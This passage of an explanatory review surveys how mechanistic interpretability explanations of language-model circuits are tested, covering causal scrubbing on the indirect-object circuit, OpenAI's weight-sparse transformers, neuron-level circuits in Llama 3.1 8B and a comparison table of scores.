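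Whether two explanations are equivalent depends on which interventions the test allows. Two redundant sub-circuits are equivalent if a researcher only runs each one alone, but not if the researcher disables one inside the full model. Some gate labels disagree only about combinations of neuron values that ordinary inputs never produce. These labels are equivalent on ordinary inputs, but a researcher can tell them apart by setting the two neurons separately to create those combinations. Anyone who calls two explanations equivalent therefore has to specify the interventions.

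### Asking only for prediction and control

The last option is to stop requiring a unique explanation and accept that several could be acceptable at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model for answering a stated range of questions about the network, such as what would happen if someone changed an activation. Researchers would report how often the explanation's answers are wrong, how uncertain that estimate is, and how it compares with results on randomized networks.

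This standard is stricter than it sounds, because it rejects the nonlinear maps once the questions include new names, and one of the readings of $p$ and $q$ once they include changes to $p$. But explanations that agree on every question asked so far can still disagree about the next one, so someone who wants to predict a model's behavior in an unfamiliar situation has to choose between them without guidance from their scores.

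## How published circuit analyses score on each standard

Researchers have rarely applied more than two or three of the standards to the same explanation. The table below gives results for the explanations covered so far and for three newer projects. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) studies models that OpenAI trained to have mostly zero weights. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) builds circuits from the individual neurons of an ordinary language model. *Sparse Transformer* also builds circuits from individual neurons, but in a small model where only eight neurons per layer are active at a time.

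A dash means that none of the works discussed gives a result, not that the explanation failed.

| Analysis | Causal scrubbing | Circuit metrics | Replacement model | Description length or proof | New inputs and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parenthesis checker | 93% for a broad hypothesis, 72% for the full one (0% = shuffled labels) | — | — | — | — |
| Induction in a two-layer model | 35% at first, 86% after revision (0% = induction heads receive a different text) | An induction circuit passed two of three statistical tests | — | — | — |
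| Modular addition | Held up quite well, by one commenter's account; no figure | — | — | Relative error proven to be below 0.48 to 0.70; actual error 0.03 to 0.05 | — |
| Largest of four numbers (Max-of-K) | — | — | — | Guaranteed accuracy 95.3%; actual accuracy 99.92% | — |
| Indirect object identification | 50% and 22% of the logit difference (0% = no preference between the names) | 87% faithfulness with mean ablation; incompleteness score up to 3.09, against a logit difference of 3.56; failed all three statistical tests | — | — | Errors rose from 0.7% to 23.4% on sentences designed to cause them |
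| Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku | — | — | Normalized reconstruction error of 21.7% for the CLT (0% = exact) | — | Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, in the researchers' own judgment |
| Circuits in weight-sparse transformers | Not fully faithful, by the researchers' own account; no overall score | Task loss of 0.15 with everything else at its mean; much higher loss without the circuit | — | — | Predicted two ways to make a model misjudge nested lists |
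| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | — | Faithfulness near 1 and removal score near 0 with about 200 neurons (mean ablation) | — | — | Steering one neuron changed the top answer to most of 50 questions |
| Neurons in the Sparse Transformer | — | Median of 12 neurons to reach 95% of the model's probability (zero ablation) | — | — | Reversing a "hunger" neuron made "eat" much less likely |

Percentages in different columns are not comparable because they measure different things. The 95.3% for Max-of-K is an accuracy, while the 87% for indirect object identification is a share of a logit difference. Percentages within a column are not directly comparable either, because their zero points differ.

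### Causal scrubbing on the name circuit

Alexandre Variengien, one of the researchers who discovered the indirect object identification circuit, reported scrubbing results for it in a comment. Buck Shlegeris called the results mediocre. Variengien tested two versions of the hypothesis, in both cases replacing activations that were irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from a sentence with the same template but different names.

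The first version followed the published circuit. It specified which heads influence which others, at which token positions, and whether through queries, keys or values. It left all the MLP layers alone because Wang and colleagues had not studied them. The scrubbed model's average logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original.

The second version included stronger claims about how information travels. Heads inside the circuit could influence one another only directly, not through MLP layers, and the name movers could get their keys and values only from the first MLP layer at the two names. The average logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original.

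Results varied widely between samples, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first experiment, though with 100 samples the average is uncertain by only about 6 points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model would have preferred the wrong name about one time in five. Variengien suspected that different names activate different structures inside GPT-2 small.

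He gave two reasons for the gap between 50% and the published 87%. Resampling does more damage than mean ablation here, and scrubbing tests paths, while the faithfulness test covers only nodes. In the faithfulness test, the name movers at the end of the sentence still receive the correct output of the induction heads at the second "John". Scrubbing removes that information unless it arrives by a route the hypothesis includes. The faithfulness score therefore includes the effect of connections that the circuit's diagram leaves out.

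Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but not bad enough to make him strongly question the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behavior, but that many other paths also matter and have no short description.

An earlier mistake had also made some of the heads look unimportant. *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification* reports that the researchers who found the circuit first calculated the means for ablation from sentences of the same kind as the ones they were testing. Every such sentence repeats a name, so the means still carried the information that a name had occurred twice. Ablating the induction and duplicate-token heads, which detect the repetition, therefore had little effect. The researchers corrected this by calculating the means from sentences with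 three unrelated names.

### How OpenAI finds circuits in weight-sparse models

Leo Gao and his colleagues tried to make the model itself easier to explain. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many channels.

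The nodes in their circuits are much smaller than attention heads. Each node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one residual channel at a point where a layer reads or writes. Each edge is one nonzero weight.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. At that loss, the correct answer has a probability of about 86%, on geometric average. A coin flip would have a loss of 0.69. Their pruning method works as follows:

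1. Give every node $i$ a gate $g_i$, which is 1 if the node stays in the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. The node then outputs $g_i x_i + (1-g_i)\bar x_i$, where $x_i$ is its usual activation and $\bar x_i$ is its mean over the training data. The gates are the same for every prompt and token position.
2. Train the gates to minimize the task loss plus a penalty for each open gate, $\text{task loss} + k\sum_i g_i$. A gate can't be partly open, so the training uses a smooth approximation to decide which way to adjust it.
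3. Keep just enough nodes to reach a loss of 0.15. Since the pruned model is often over- or underconfident, shift and rescale its final logits. Gao and colleagues say it's unclear whether this step is principled in general.
4. Repeat the process with different settings, for a total of 256 pruning runs per task and model.

On average, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first MLP layer turns the opening quotation mark into two signals, one for its presence and one for its kind. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

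Even this small circuit explains only part of what its components do. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers are individually interpretable, far more than in dense models, but cautions that the same weight can contribute differently to different circuits.

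### Sufficiency, necessity and cost

Gao and colleagues check that a circuit is sufficient by setting everything outside the circuit to its mean value and confirming that the model can still do the task. They check that it is necessary by ablating only the circuit, and find that performance collapses. The second check is the circuit-removal test, so it is only weak evidence that nothing is missing from the circuit.

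The circuit for nested lists has better support. According to Gao and colleagues, the model represents nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. If so, unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should make the model treat a flat list as nested, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model treats the list as flat. Both predictions held in the intact model. Long lists also caused errors in similarly capable dense models, which could mean that those models use the same mechanism or just that long lists are difficult. However, the errors closely followed the strength of the signal that the explanation identifies, which would be unlikely if the explanation were wrong.

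Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully satisfy causal scrubbing. Their explanation treats some activations as equivalent. To test how nearly interchangeable these are, they allowed each node only two values. This worked for some tasks but not others, partly because some nodes carry more than two meanings. One node, for example, takes different values outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. In early experiments, circuits were also much harder to find when irrelevant nodes took resampled values instead of means.

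They still defend mean ablation against the common alternative of swapping activations between paired prompts. In one of their tasks, the model has to determine whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a swap leaves the name intact, and a circuit can score well without the part that copies it. Replacing activations with their mean over all the training data removes the name, so the circuit has to include that part to score well.

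Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. They attribute part of this to current hardware, which multiplies dense matrices efficiently, but think that no hardware could close the gap entirely. They had not managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took about a day of a researcher's work.

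As a possible way around this problem, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Changing the channel that encodes the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, and translating that change into the dense one, made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

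### Circuits that pruning creates

The pruning method scores a circuit on how well it does the task, without checking that it works the way the model does. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* shows that the two can differ. It largely reproduces OpenAI's main result in similar models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but the advantage on the third was small and inconsistent.

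The pruning method was then tested on a nonsense task. The model should normally continue a prompt such as "when Rita left," with "she", but this task required "when" after female names and "is" after male ones. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. That is larger than the circuit of about 10 nodes needed for the normal pronoun task, but still very small for something the model was never trained to do.

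Circuits for the sensible tasks also differed from the model. In the intact model, one head attends from the end of the prompt to the name. The pruned circuit has no queries or keys for this head, so the head attends equally to every word. The circuit can still do the task because the head's remaining value channels are active almost only on names. Other nodes changed meaning, including one that is active on male names in the intact model but on female names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit.

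The clearest test used sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", which the model should continue with "her". When the two names have different genders, a model can get the pronoun right by following either of two rules: choose the pronoun that matches the first name, or choose the opposite of the pronoun that matches the second. If both names are female, the second rule wrongly gives "him". The intact model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. One hundred pruning runs, using only different-gender prompts, produced 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits failed on nearly all same-gender prompts.

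These results don't directly refute OpenAI's published circuits. The author used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name then needed about 100 nodes. The author also blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. But OpenAI's method has the same objective, so the circuits it found, which average one-sixteenth the size, could include some of this kind. The nested-list circuit is less open to this doubt because predictions based on it held in the intact model.

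A commenter on the replication had seen similar problems in other work. The commenter's explanation was that a very large graph allows so many possible sets of ablations that one can usually find a set whose effects cancel to produce the right answer. The commenter recommended ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets instead, as Bushnaq and colleagues do.

Normalization can also inflate a small circuit's score. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalization step scales it back up, which magnifies the few contributions that remain. Fixing the scaling at its original values made the circuits much larger. These circuits generalized better to same-gender prompts in a larger model but worse in a smaller one.

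### Individual neurons as nodes

Arora and colleagues question whether researchers need special models or dictionaries. Researchers usually use SAEs because circuits made of neurons are too large, but Arora and colleagues say earlier comparisons used the wrong units. An MLP layer computes the activations of its neurons, then mixes them to produce its output. Earlier work treated the coordinates of that output as the neurons. Using the activations from before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

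They also changed how they ranked neurons. For a sentence $x$ beginning "The parents" and a counterpart $x'$ beginning "The parent", let $m$ be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The score of a neuron $v$ is

$$\text{score}(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right],$$

or the change in the neuron's activation times the sensitivity of the answer to that neuron. They calculate the sensitivity in a simplified copy of the model that fixes attention patterns and treats other nonlinear steps as linear. They use this copy only to choose the neurons and run all the final tests on the original model.

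Arora and colleagues tested four kinds of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 pairs of sentences to choose neurons and 40 other pairs to test them. They calculated faithfulness and the removal score with the same formulas as Marks and colleagues, using mean ablation. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both, comparable to the best results with SAE features, without error nodes. But the graph did not include attention heads as nodes, so the 200 neurons explain only the MLP layers' part in the behavior.

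A list of neurons also doesn't specify how they interact. When Arora and colleagues tested connections between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Arora and colleagues also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and seemed to go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's categories.

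The match is partly due to selection, because the researchers knew the categories when they chose the neurons. The interventions are better evidence. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer as expected for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Steering a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 similar questions.

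Arora and colleagues point out that Anthropic compared its CLTs only with neurons selected by how active they were, not with neurons ranked in this way, so it is unclear how much the CLT adds.

### The Sparse Transformer as a testbed

The model in *Sparse Transformer* has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the 8 most active at each token. Restricting the activations instead of the weights pushes neurons to specialize. A language model described 100 neurons, then used the descriptions to predict which new texts would activate each one. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

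The circuits cover one prompt at a time. If $P$ is the probability of the word the model is expected to produce, the two scores are

$$F=\frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{model}}}, \qquad C=\frac{P_{\text{model without circuit}}}{P_{\text{model}}},$$

with ablated neurons set to zero. Here $C$ is a circuit-removal score, so 0 is ideal. Unlike Marks and colleagues' formulas, these don't subtract a baseline, so $F$ is 0 only if the circuit gives the word no probability at all.

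The model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". A circuit of 11 neurons has $F=0.95$ and $C=0.2$. Some of its neurons respond to words like "looking for something", others respond to a character's hunger, and others promote "eat" directly. Reversing the hunger neuron made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Removing 11 random neurons left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged.

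Of 16 prompts tested, 15 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that reached $F=0.95$, with a median size of 12. The removal scores were less consistent. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons recovered 96% of the probability of "mirror", but removing them still left 90% of it. Removing an expanded circuit of 20 neurons left 63%. The model evidently has several ways to produce "mirror", and a small, faithful circuit can miss most of them.

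Because the model's own neurons are known and mostly interpretable, they also provide a ground truth for testing dictionary methods. The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, giving each the correct numbers of total and active features. Normalized error was about 1% for the transcoder and about 4% for the SAE. But the average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output direction and the closest learned one was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.46 for the SAE. At a similarity of 0.71, the learned direction accounts for about half of the true one's squared length. A dictionary can therefore have nearly perfect reconstruction and still divide the computation into different parts from the model's own.

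### How often attribution graphs give insight

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's companion to "Circuit Tracing", estimates that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku come from those prompts.

Unlike the scores in the table, this figure measures whether researchers were satisfied with a graph, and people can be satisfied with a wrong explanation, as the BERT experiment showed. A graph counted as a failure may also be correct but too tangled to read. The estimate is still useful because it indicates roughly how many attempts lie behind the published examples. Most circuit papers don't report how many behaviors researchers tried to explain and abandoned.

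### Specific claims score lower

Within a single analysis, scores usually fall as the claims become more specific. The score for the parenthesis checker fell from 93% to 72% as Redwood Research added claims about where the heads get their information, and the score for the name circuit fell from 50% to 22% when Variengien added similar claims. In Llama, a list of 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful, while a list of the connections between neurons was much longer and less faithful. The induction scores rose as the team revised its explanation, but largely because the team allowed the heads to use more information.

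A fair comparison of two explanations therefore requires the same level of detail in both, but the analyses in the table don't use the same units. The name circuit has 26 heads and OpenAI's circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes, but each head has 64 channels, so the name circuit would have well over 1,600 nodes in OpenAI's units.

### Strict tests outside small models

None of the explanations of ordinary language models in the table has passed a strict test. The name circuit did badly under causal scrubbing, the worst knockouts and the statistical tests of Shi and colleagues. The successes come from small models. The tight proof in the table is for a one-layer model, and only the two built-in circuits passed all the statistical tests. The image classifiers with certified circuits were also very small, though their tasks weren't algorithmic.

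Many cells are empty, so the pattern could be partly due to researchers not having tried some of the tests. For example, nobody seems to have published a causal scrubbing score for the Llama neurons or for attribution graphs on Haiku.

The table probably also makes the methods look better than they are, because researchers chose most of these behaviors for being easy to explain. Wang and colleagues picked indirect object identification largely because it is a crisp, algorithmic task, and *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification* calls this approach "streetlight interpretability". Gao and colleagues interpreted the three circuits that looked simplest, and the Sparse Transformer prompts were limited to those where the model gave one next word a probability of at least 80%. Wang and colleagues suspect that most behaviors of language models consist of huge numbers of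 correlations and rules of thumb, spread over many components that each contribute a little.
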